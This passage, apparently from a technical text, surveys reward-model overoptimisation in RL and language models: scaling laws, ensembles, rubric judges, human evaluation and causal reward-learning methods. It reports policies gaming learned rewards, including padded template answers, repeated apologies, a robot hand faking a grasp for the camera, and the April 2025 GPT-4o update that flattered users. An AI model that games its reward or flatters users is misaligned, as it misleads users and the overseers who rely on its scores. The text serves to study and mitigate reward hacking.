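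To distinguish arbitrary errors from causal confusion, one can fit several rewards to the same comparisons with different random seeds and train new agents on each. Arbitrary errors should vary between rewards, as they did in the two-room grid, and averaging the rewards should reduce them. If the data favour the wrong feature, most of the networks should learn it and the new agents should fail in similar ways. Averaging would then preserve the error, which is also a reason for caution about reward ensembles in language models. The test is not conclusive, because networks with the same design can extrapolate with the same bias even when the data don't favour a wrong feature.

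Training several agents on each reward, as McKinney and colleagues did, helps separate the effect of the reward from chance in policy training. If all five agents fail on one reward and all succeed on another, the difference probably lies in the rewards. If agents trained on the same reward split between success and failure, chance matters too, although the reward may still contain an exploit that only some agents find.

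Adding the missing comparisons is a good way to fix a learned reward, but it doesn't show what was wrong with it. Labelled clips of failed reaches for the key would correct an arbitrary guess, but they would also correct a causally confused reward, because they would break the correlation that misled it. The two faults can also occur together. With the spinning arm in Reacher, the network had to extrapolate to unfamiliar speeds, but a slight correlation in the data determined the direction of its error. To establish the correlation's role, Tien and colleagues had to examine how the learned reward responded to each input.

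## Language models: a stronger model or human judges in place of the true reward

No program can compute the true reward for a good summary or sound medical advice. Researchers who run the optimisation test on a language model therefore score the optimised policy with a stand-in reward, usually the output of a stronger model, or ask people to judge its replies. They score the policy at several points during optimisation and compare later versions with earlier ones, and they seldom train a reference policy. As in the Atari experiments, an inversion occurs when predicted reward rises between two versions while the stand-in reward falls.

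### A large reward model labels data for small ones

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022 because measuring a whole curve with human judges would have cost too much. In place of the judges, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences.

A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of replies to the same prompts. The stand-in for the true reward scored both replies, and the researchers always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for validation. They then optimised the policy against each smaller model, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with both that model and the stand-in.

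In this experiment, the stand-in is the true reward by definition because it produced every label. If the small model's scores diverge from the stand-in's, the small model has failed to match the function that labelled its data. This is true even if the stand-in is a poor judge of writing, but how well it judges writing matters a great deal when someone applies the finding to human preferences.

The researchers also made the scores easier to compare. They shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the stand-in's scores to a variance of 1, and rescaled each small model's scores to predict the stand-in's preferences as well as possible on validation data. The difference between the two curves is therefore more meaningful than it is for the robot rewards. The rescaling may still be wrong for heavily optimised replies, which the validation data did not cover.

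### Where the stand-in reward peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the stand-in reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence directly from the number of replies:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 replies gives a divergence of 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. The stand-in reward $R$, measured as a gain over the starting policy, followed a different curve for each method:

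$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation improves the replies at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the curve bends downwards. The researchers fitted both to the data. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right near the start.

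For best-of-n, the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.16$, the stand-in reward peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.0, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 replies. The curve is very flat near the peak, with a gain of 0.94 at 100 replies and 0.93 at 60,000, so a noisy experiment could easily miss the peak.

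The same calculation for reinforcement learning puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at a divergence of 20, where the gain is 0.90. Because the ratio of the coefficients is in the exponent, a small error in either coefficient can move the peak a lot. Lowering $\beta$ by a tenth, to 0.18, moves the peak to a divergence of 35.

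Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for predicted reward, which kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$ at high divergence.

### Size of the models and amount of data

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so the peak comes later and is higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

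A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher stand-in reward and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the stand-in reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. A KL penalty did not improve the stand-in reward at a given divergence and acted like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence of 10 can be heavy optimisation for best-of-n but light for reinforcement learning. When they plotted the stand-in reward against predicted reward instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

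The original experiments did not establish how the peak depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters and learned rewards of 0.6 to 4 billion. It varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest stand-in reward at any $n$ up to 8,192. This peak rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Multiplying the data by 500, from the smallest set to the largest, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%.

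Their explanation treats optimisation as picking a winner from a limited pool. $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different replies, and the labels carry no information about any other reply. If the quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain from optimisation is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. A developer should therefore let the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the data.

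The fit is close, but it does not show that this formula is the right one. For the smallest learned reward, $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation and $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2%. New comparisons always came with new prompts, so the effect of more labels cannot be separated from that of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted sampled replies rather than training a policy.

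### Ensembles and refitted rewards

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles on language models, using a 7-billion-parameter model in place of the true reward. They fitted five reward models to the same data with different random seeds, and flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. Under best-of-n, optimising the lowest of the five scores prevented overoptimisation, as did optimising the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Optimising the plain average still failed when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

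Ensembles help only with errors that their members do not share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limit with a standard formula. If $J$ judges have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, and a thousand reduce it only to 50%. In the reported measurements, panels of four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

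Another remedy is to refit the reward as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels, should add $\beta d \log k$ to the stand-in reward. With the illustrative values above, four rounds would add 1.24 to a gain of 0.90. They did not test the prediction's assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

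*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a later experiment. A small reward model learned to predict an expert model's scores. Each update made the small model agree with the expert again, but the policy always overoptimised it again within 200 training steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments withstood optimisation better.

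Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refitted the reward without new labels. They attribute overoptimisation to distribution shift. If a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training fits it to approximate them as well as possible on the starting policy's replies, and even unlimited data of that kind will not make it the best approximation for a later policy. Their method weights each old comparison by how likely the current policy is to write the two replies, relative to the starting policy. They refit the reward with these weights, continue training the policy and repeat.

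On Reddit post summarisation, the stand-in preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after the corrected method, averaged over three seeds. However, the reweighting was extremely mild, because the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001. Even a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times as likely counted at most about 10% more. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from letting the policy move further from the original, and a smaller part from correcting the reward.

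### Language models that grade against a rubric

By 2026, many developers had replaced the fitted reward model with a language model that grades replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the language model judges the reply to meet. Although this reward is not fitted to preference pairs, a policy can still exploit its flaws, and the test works the same way.

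In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded the policy's answers to a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost twenty times as much and stood in for the true reward. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The reward on the training questions reached about 98%, so it alone would not have revealed the decline.

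The remedy was to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. The table compares ordinary training with runs that dropped about half the criteria at each step.

| Task | Criteria dropped | Stand-in score, best | Stand-in score, steps 400–600 | Training reward, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 98.0% |
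| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 97.6% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 94.8% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 95.7% |

Dropping criteria changed the peak very little but slowed the decline that followed. Each condition had only one run, so the two-point difference on the medical task could be chance. On the science task, the ordinary run fell more than 21 points from its peak, a decline much too large to dismiss as chance.

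A stronger training judge narrows the gap between predicted and true reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three leading models from different companies in place of the true reward. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The difference also appeared on an independent medical benchmark, where the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

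High held-out accuracy can be misleading with these judges too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model, fitted to Reddit users' votes on short stories, in place of the true reward. This model labelled story pairs for smaller judges, some of which reasoned in writing before choosing while others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the larger model more often on fixed pairs, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak score from the larger model.

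How the policies compare depends on when they are measured. One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. By then it was behind a policy rated 542, whose judge was the same size but had received no special training. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, the largest policy peaked earliest, around step 130, compared with step 320 for a policy half its size. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected when the peak came, but they measured divergence rather than training steps, so the two results may be compatible.

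### People as the judges

Using human judges avoids assuming that a model can represent what people want. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of the test in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They optimised summarisation policies to different degrees against a reward model, then asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

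Human evaluation is expensive, so few studies measure a whole curve in this way. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead split their human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The scores agreed at first and diverged as training continued. The reward models were also less accurate at choosing between two replies when both had high scores, and optimisation moves the policy towards such replies. The second model is a weak substitute for the true reward, however, because a bias shared by the human judges would appear in both halves of the data.

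People and model judges can disagree about the policies that exploit a learned reward. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) compared seven language models, including several trained with different rewards. One of these rewards rose strongly with answer length, and by step 60 the policy trained on it was writing the maximum of 1,024 tokens every time. Human rankings of the seven models largely matched those of a model judge, except that people ranked this policy lower. Good average agreement between people and a model judge is therefore weak evidence that the judge will detect an exploit.

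Human approval can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that, from the camera's angle, it appeared to grasp a ball without grasping it. The true reward is whether the hand holds the ball, but the people who judged the clips approved of them, so asking them again would have confirmed the mistake.

A similar problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

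The update had done well in the standard offline evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the update because the other results were good.

OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish curves of predicted and true reward, so this was not a controlled optimisation test. But the case shows how a human check can fail when it measures the same thing as the training signal. OpenAI used users' ratings to help train the model, then used users' reactions to help decide whether to approve it. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, they will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial. The expert testers, who were asked a broader question, were the ones who noticed a problem.

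### When the stand-in makes the same mistakes

When a stronger model or human judges stand in for the true reward, the test can reveal an error in the learned reward only if the stand-in does not share it. If both overrate long answers, both scores rise as the answers grow longer, and the test misses the error. The risk is considerable when the stand-in is a model, because the two models often come from the same family, learn from similar data or follow the same instructions.

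In the rubric experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so it could detect when the judge wrongly marked a criterion as met, but not when a reply lacked a quality that the rubric failed to mention. When strong judges compared replies without the rubric, they preferred the model from before training, even though the policy had trained with the stronger judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such rewards, reports this preference on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

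In the story-writing experiments, the stand-in for the true reward came from the same model family as the smaller judges and answered without reasoning. It may therefore have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. Raychev and colleagues checked this with a different judge, which preferred the policies trained by the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to an even split to confirm the original ranking. This second judge was also from the same family. One highly rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line. A reader of several stories would notice this at once, but a judge that sees only two at a time has little chance to penalise it.

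Training against a good judge can make this test less reliable, because the policy may learn to fool the stand-in too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that, with enough training, a relatively weak policy can discover patterns that mislead much stronger judges. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies that fooled both the training judge and the stand-in, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Both judges' scores then keep rising, as they would if the policy had really improved.

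Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' own scores can rule out an error that all the judges share. Suppose that every judge gives one reply 8 points and another 6. The first reply may be better by 2 points, or the two may be equally good and every judge may overrate the first by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, and the judges agree perfectly. Adding one stronger judge doesn't settle the question unless we know something about that judge's errors. Two outside measures, such as an exact answer checker and a model from another family, can help if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors.

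Such measures are hardest to find for open-ended tasks, where they would be most useful. Afrin and Shihab compared two stand-ins from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, a learned reward could pass or fail depending on which stand-in the researcher chose.

If the stand-in score keeps rising, the policy may have improved or may be exploiting an error that the stand-in shares with the learned reward. If the stand-in score falls while predicted reward rises, the two must differ on something that changed during training. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either cannot cause this, because it would shift a whole curve up or down without changing its shape. The stand-in could still be wrong if its errors grow as the policy's style becomes less familiar. Checking a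 sample of replies from late in training, by hand or with a different kind of stand-in, is sensible before attributing the divergence to the learned reward.

### Overoptimisation with and without a spurious feature

Even with a reliable stand-in for the true reward, the test measures only overoptimisation, which can happen without causal confusion. Aouad and colleagues' theory contains no features, yet the gain it predicts still levels off once the information in the comparisons runs out.

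A score that peaks and then falls does not show what caused the fall either. Gao and colleagues' smallest reward models had 2,000 times fewer parameters than the stand-in and may have been too small to represent its preferences. Ackermann and colleagues' account requires only that the reward model be an imperfect approximation fitted to the wrong replies. Neither explanation requires the reward model to have learned a particular correlate, such as length or flattery, although its errors could take that form.

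Yang and colleagues also examined what the overoptimised policy wrote. Its late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on the science task every one of them ran to the length limit. When the training judge erred, it was almost always too lenient. It accepted many criteria that the stand-in rejected, but the reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria. This fits a policy that has learned to satisfy the judge with a template. It does not prove that the template caused the high scores, because the content of the answers changed at the same time.

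*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by planting known biases in the judge before training. When the training score and the stand-in score then diverge, the researchers already know of a bias that could have caused it. With an ordinary learned reward, researchers don't have that knowledge, so they have to find the cause by changing one feature of the replies at a time and measuring how the score changes.

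## Tracing a failure to a spurious feature

An inversion proves that the learned reward ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, but it doesn't show why. In Reacher, the learned reward scores a spinning arm higher than one that usually touches the target. The network could have learned this ranking because high joint speed accompanied good behaviour in the data, because the data contained almost no spinning, or because some labels were wrong. The right repair depends on the cause, since deleting joint speed from the inputs would remove a misleading correlation but would not correct a wrong label.

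### Rival explanations of an inversion

Each explanation predicts a particular result from a further experiment.

| Explanation | Further experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlate | Change only the suspected feature and rescore the behaviour | Predicted reward changes although true reward does not |
| Missing data | Label comparisons that include the optimised policy's behaviour, then fit a new reward | The inversion disappears |
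| Label noise | Relabel the same pairs more carefully, then fit a new reward | The inversion disappears without any new behaviour in the data |
| Unobserved cause | Give the network the input it lacked, then fit a new reward | The inversion disappears with the same pairs and labels |
| Arbitrary extrapolation | Fit several rewards to the same data with different random seeds | The rewards disagree about the optimised policy's behaviour |

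The explanations overlap. The reward network still relies on a spurious correlate after training only if too few comparisons contradict it, so new data can remove that reliance as well as fill a gap in the training data. Noisy labels can also make the network rely more on an irrelevant input.

To attribute a failure to a particular feature, a researcher has to show that the feature correlated with the true reward in the training data, that the learned reward depends on it, and that this dependence is strong enough to reverse the ranking. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because the learned reward may not depend on the feature.

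Sometimes the suspected feature is a real cause of the reward, but the network uses it in the wrong form, as with the signed distance in Feeding. Moving the spoon changes both the predicted and the true reward, so the researcher should check whether they change in the same direction.

### Saliency maps over time

A saliency map shows how strongly a network's output responds to each input. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* applied such maps to reward networks in 2020. The simplest kind, raw gradient saliency, is the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to each input. Single pixels rarely matter in large images, so for those the researchers used occlusion maps, blurring one region at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed.

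Tien and colleagues added a time dimension. They ran the optimised policy once, passed the run through the reward network, and computed the gradient for every input at every time step. They also recorded how much each input varied during the run. Both quantities matter, because the effect of an input $x_i$ on the predicted reward $\hat r$ is roughly

$$\Delta \hat r \approx \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta x_i.$$

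An input with a slight gradient can affect the learned reward more than one with a steep gradient if it varies over a much larger range. Multiplying each gradient by the input's range accounts for this and also removes the dependence on units. For example, measuring joint speed in degrees per second instead of radians per second makes the gradient about 57 times smaller and the range about 57 times larger, so their product stays the same.

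In Reacher, joint speed correlated only weakly with true reward, so the learned reward had only a slight positive gradient for speed. The spinning policy made speed vary far more than any other kind of input, so this gradient largely determined the predicted reward.

The predicted rewards suggest that even a small gradient could produce this failure. The spinning policy's predicted reward exceeds the reference policy's by 41.6 points over a 50-step episode, or about 0.83 points per step. If the gradient is 0.02 points per radian per second, a difference of 2 radians per second between two training trajectories changes the predicted reward by only 0.04 points per step, which other inputs easily outweigh. An extra 42 radians per second would account for the spinning policy's entire lead.

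In the map, the learned reward also favoured torque at the second joint at almost every time step, although the true reward penalises torque at both joints. The learned reward did penalise torque at the first joint, which drives the spin, so the gain from speed and other inputs must have outweighed that penalty.

In Feeding, examining the gradient over time reveals the signed-distance error, because the gradient keeps the same sign even after the spoon passes the mouth. Averaging the gradient over the run could hide this.

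### How a map can mislead

A saliency map suggests a hypothesis about what the network computes, which the researcher then has to test. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* gives an example on a small grid where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal in one of two corners. The researchers trained a network to predict the reward from images taken before and after each step. The true reward depends on whether the agent now covers a goal that was visible before the step, but the saliency map showed that the network used almost nothing from the earlier image.

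They guessed that the network gave a high reward whenever the later image contained no goal, since an agent standing on the goal hides it. They confirmed this by editing the images. When they deleted the goal, the network predicted a reward close to 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, it predicted about 0 although the agent had just reached the first.

This reward was plainly wrong, but in a grid with goals in both corners, a policy trained on it earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward. The fault would become serious if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the learned reward would favour going to that object. To explain a failure by a spurious dependence, the researcher therefore has to show both that the dependence exists and that the optimised policy benefited from it.

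Two Atari games from the same paper show that an occlusion map can predict policy performance poorly. The map highlighted the ball in Breakout, which is a sensible thing for the reward to depend on, but in Seaquest it highlighted the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. The policy trained on the learned reward reached 39% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward in Breakout and 41% in Seaquest, although an inspector would probably trust the Breakout reward more. When the researchers hid the score display, the learned Seaquest reward became much noisier, but the policy still reached 58% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, also trained with the display hidden.

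Those percentages also depend on how well each policy trained, so they are an imprecise measure of reward quality. But they show that a reassuring map doesn't guarantee a good policy. The paper warns that its methods could give engineers "a false sense of security", because they can reveal problems but may also miss them.

A gradient describes the network only near the inputs where the researcher computes it. A gradient map computed on ordinary feeding trajectories would look the same for the correct distance formula and the faulty signed one. Tien and colleagues could see the difference because they computed theirs on a run of the optimised policy, which moved the spoon behind the head.

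A map can also highlight a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. When the reward network could not observe the food, its map showed too much weight on a joint angle that has no effect on the true reward. Someone who saw only the map might have removed the joint angle, but the network would still have lacked the information needed to distinguish feeding from spilling.

### Changing one feature at a time

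A gradient measures only how the learned reward responds to a very small change. A stronger test changes the suspected feature by a large amount, keeps everything else fixed and compares the scores. For Reacher, a researcher could replace only the joint speeds in the spinning policy's recorded steps with those of the reference policy. If the learned reward then ranked the spinning arm below the reference, the inverted ranking would depend on joint speed. If the ranking stayed the same, other faults would be enough to sustain it.

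The edited steps might describe impossible movements, and a network can respond erratically to combinations of inputs that were not in its training data. Trying several sizes of change helps, because a steady trend in the score is more convincing than a single jump.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model trained on it kept apologising, which inflated its reward, and training collapsed. The paper presents this as a single case and does not measure how much an apology added to the score.

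A controlled version would add an apology to replies that don't need one and delete it from replies that contain one. Adding an apology also makes a reply longer, so the researcher should add a neutral sentence of the same length to another copy of the reply. The prompts matter too, because people may rightly prefer a reply that apologises if the user is pointing out a mistake.

Such an experiment would also show how much the feature contributes to a rise in predicted reward. Suppose adding an apology to a reply raises its predicted reward by 0.8 points more than adding a neutral sentence does. During training, the share of replies with an apology rises from 5% to 95%, and the average predicted reward rises by 1.5 points. Apologies then account for about 0.72 points, or roughly half the rise, and the researcher has to look for other causes of the rest.

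Huang and colleagues also compared the policy's hidden states, the internal numerical representations it forms while processing a reply. They sorted replies by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.75 for two normal replies, 0.67 for two exploiting replies and 0.45 for one of each. Hidden states may help to detect exploitation, but this comparison doesn't identify the feature responsible.

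Editing the inputs shows which features an existing reward relies on. To find out whether the failure depends on one of them, the researcher can fit a new reward without that feature and repeat the optimisation test. Tien and colleagues did this for the nuisance features and found that removing them helped in Reacher but not in Feeding. In Reacher, they removed the joint angles and target coordinates as well as the joint speeds, so the improvement can't be credited to removing the speeds alone.

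The inversion can also persist after retraining without the suspected feature, even if the original diagnosis was right. The new network may switch to another correlate or reconstruct the deleted feature from the remaining inputs.

### Attaching reasons to preferences

Testing features one by one is slow, and a language model's replies have too many features to list. Some recent methods instead intervene on features during training, to keep the learned reward from depending on irrelevant ones.

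ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, uses the stated reason for each preference. A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable network turns the trajectory into a vector $\phi$. The method splits the trajectory vector into a part along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

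The predicted reward is the dot product of $\phi$ with a vector for the task description, so it splits into the same two parts, one along the reason and a remainder. Training makes the part along the reason predict the preference. A strict version of the training also penalises any difference in the remainder between the two trajectories. A looser version only encourages the part along the reason to differ more between the trajectories than the remainder does.

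In the two-cube experiment, this arithmetic allows the network to place colour along the direction for "larger". Training one network on tasks with opposite colours makes colour a poor feature to rely on, because size predicts the preference in every task, while colour predicts it only if the network also identifies the task.

The remainder penalty contributed much of the benefit. With two tasks and the colours swapped, removing it lowered the full strict method's average accuracy from 87% to 73%. Replacing the single reason with 16 different wordings raised accuracy on the picking task from 82% to 87%, so the method did not depend on one fixed phrase.

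A second experiment used the background as the misleading cue. In one pushing task, preferred trajectories had a blue background and rejected ones had a grey background. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, ordinary preference learning ranked 23% of pairs correctly, compared with 79% for the looser version of ReCouPLe.

The researchers trained policies on these rewards offline, using the learned reward to score a fixed set of recordings and then training each policy on the scored recordings. The policy could not try new behaviour during training and so find behaviour that the reward scored too highly. The researchers also reported the policies' task success but not their predicted reward, so the experiment does not show whether an inversion remained.

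### Editing answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present Crome, a method that uses edited text to train reward models. A language model lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. Each original and its rewrite form a new training pair, labelled in favour of the better version.

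To teach the reward model what to ignore, they attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the question, so differences in length or formatting should not affect their scores. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

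which is lowest when the scores are equal.

Crome therefore doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features in advance. But its tied pairs include only answers that don't address the question, so a reward model could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones. The rewrites are also imperfect interventions, because making an answer more accurate may make it longer too.

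Crome improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs. With a 9-billion-parameter base model that compared two answers directly, accuracy was 81.2% for ordinary training, 82.5% for an earlier method of adding training pairs and 87.8% for Crome. In tests on answers altered without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, Crome was more accurate on 21 of the 23 types of alteration. Versions trained with ties did better than a version trained only on the improved and worsened answers.

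In their main experiments, Srivastava and colleagues optimised the reward with best-of-n sampling instead of training a policy. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers Crome selected with those an ordinary reward model selected. With 32 candidates per prompt, Crome's answer won 44.8% of comparisons, the ordinary model's won 21.9%, and the rest were ties. Crome's lead grew as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 32.

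This is useful evidence, but 32 candidates correspond to a KL divergence of only about 2.5. The win rates also only compare one reward model's choices with another's. Crome could keep winning while both sets of choices got worse, so we can't tell from the win rates whether overoptimisation had begun.

### Separating causal from non-causal information

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, splits the reward model's internal representation of a reply into a "causal" part, meant to hold the relevant features, and a "non-causal" part. It computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while training changes the representation to make that prediction fail. Another loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original information, and a penalty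 limits how much information each part carries.

These losses do not guarantee that the causal and non-causal parts match their names. If people preferred longer answers in the training data, length helps predict their preferences, so the losses encourage the model to keep length in the causal part and remove it from the non-causal part. The limit on information may discard weak correlates, but the method cannot determine from preference labels whether a strong predictor is a cause.

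The researchers ran a form of the optimisation test by using PPO to train 7-billion-parameter language models on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. The table gives averages over two sets of problems like those in the training data. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also try to improve the reward model's internal representation.

| Reward model | Accuracy on preference pairs | Correct final answers after PPO |
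|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

The reward models differ by only 4 points in accuracy on preference pairs, but the policies trained on them differ by 26 points. During training with InfoRM, predicted reward diverged sharply from the share of correct answers. With CausalRM, the two followed the same trend throughout. This is good evidence that CausalRM reduced overoptimisation on these problems, but it does not show which features caused the other reward models' errors.

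In a separate analysis of length, CausalRM's average score hardly varied between short and long answers, while the other models tended to give longer answers lower scores. However, the researchers compared different answers instead of lengthening or shortening the same ones. Harder problems may need longer solutions, so part of the difference in scores could reflect the difficulty of the problems.

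Their experiment with a planted phrase is closer to a controlled intervention. In the training data for a dialogue reward model, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred replies and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both kinds, so it no longer indicated which reply was better. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 70.6% when trained and tested on unaltered data. CausalRM's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.6% in the same comparison.

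The ordinary model's accuracy drops more than the phrase alone would explain. If the researchers added the phrase to each reply independently, 42% of test pairs have it in exactly one reply. A model that always chose the reply with the phrase would get half of those pairs right. If it kept its original accuracy on the remaining pairs, it would score about 62% overall. The ordinary model scored lower than that, which suggests that learning the shortcut also made it worse at judging pairs where both replies or neither had the phrase.

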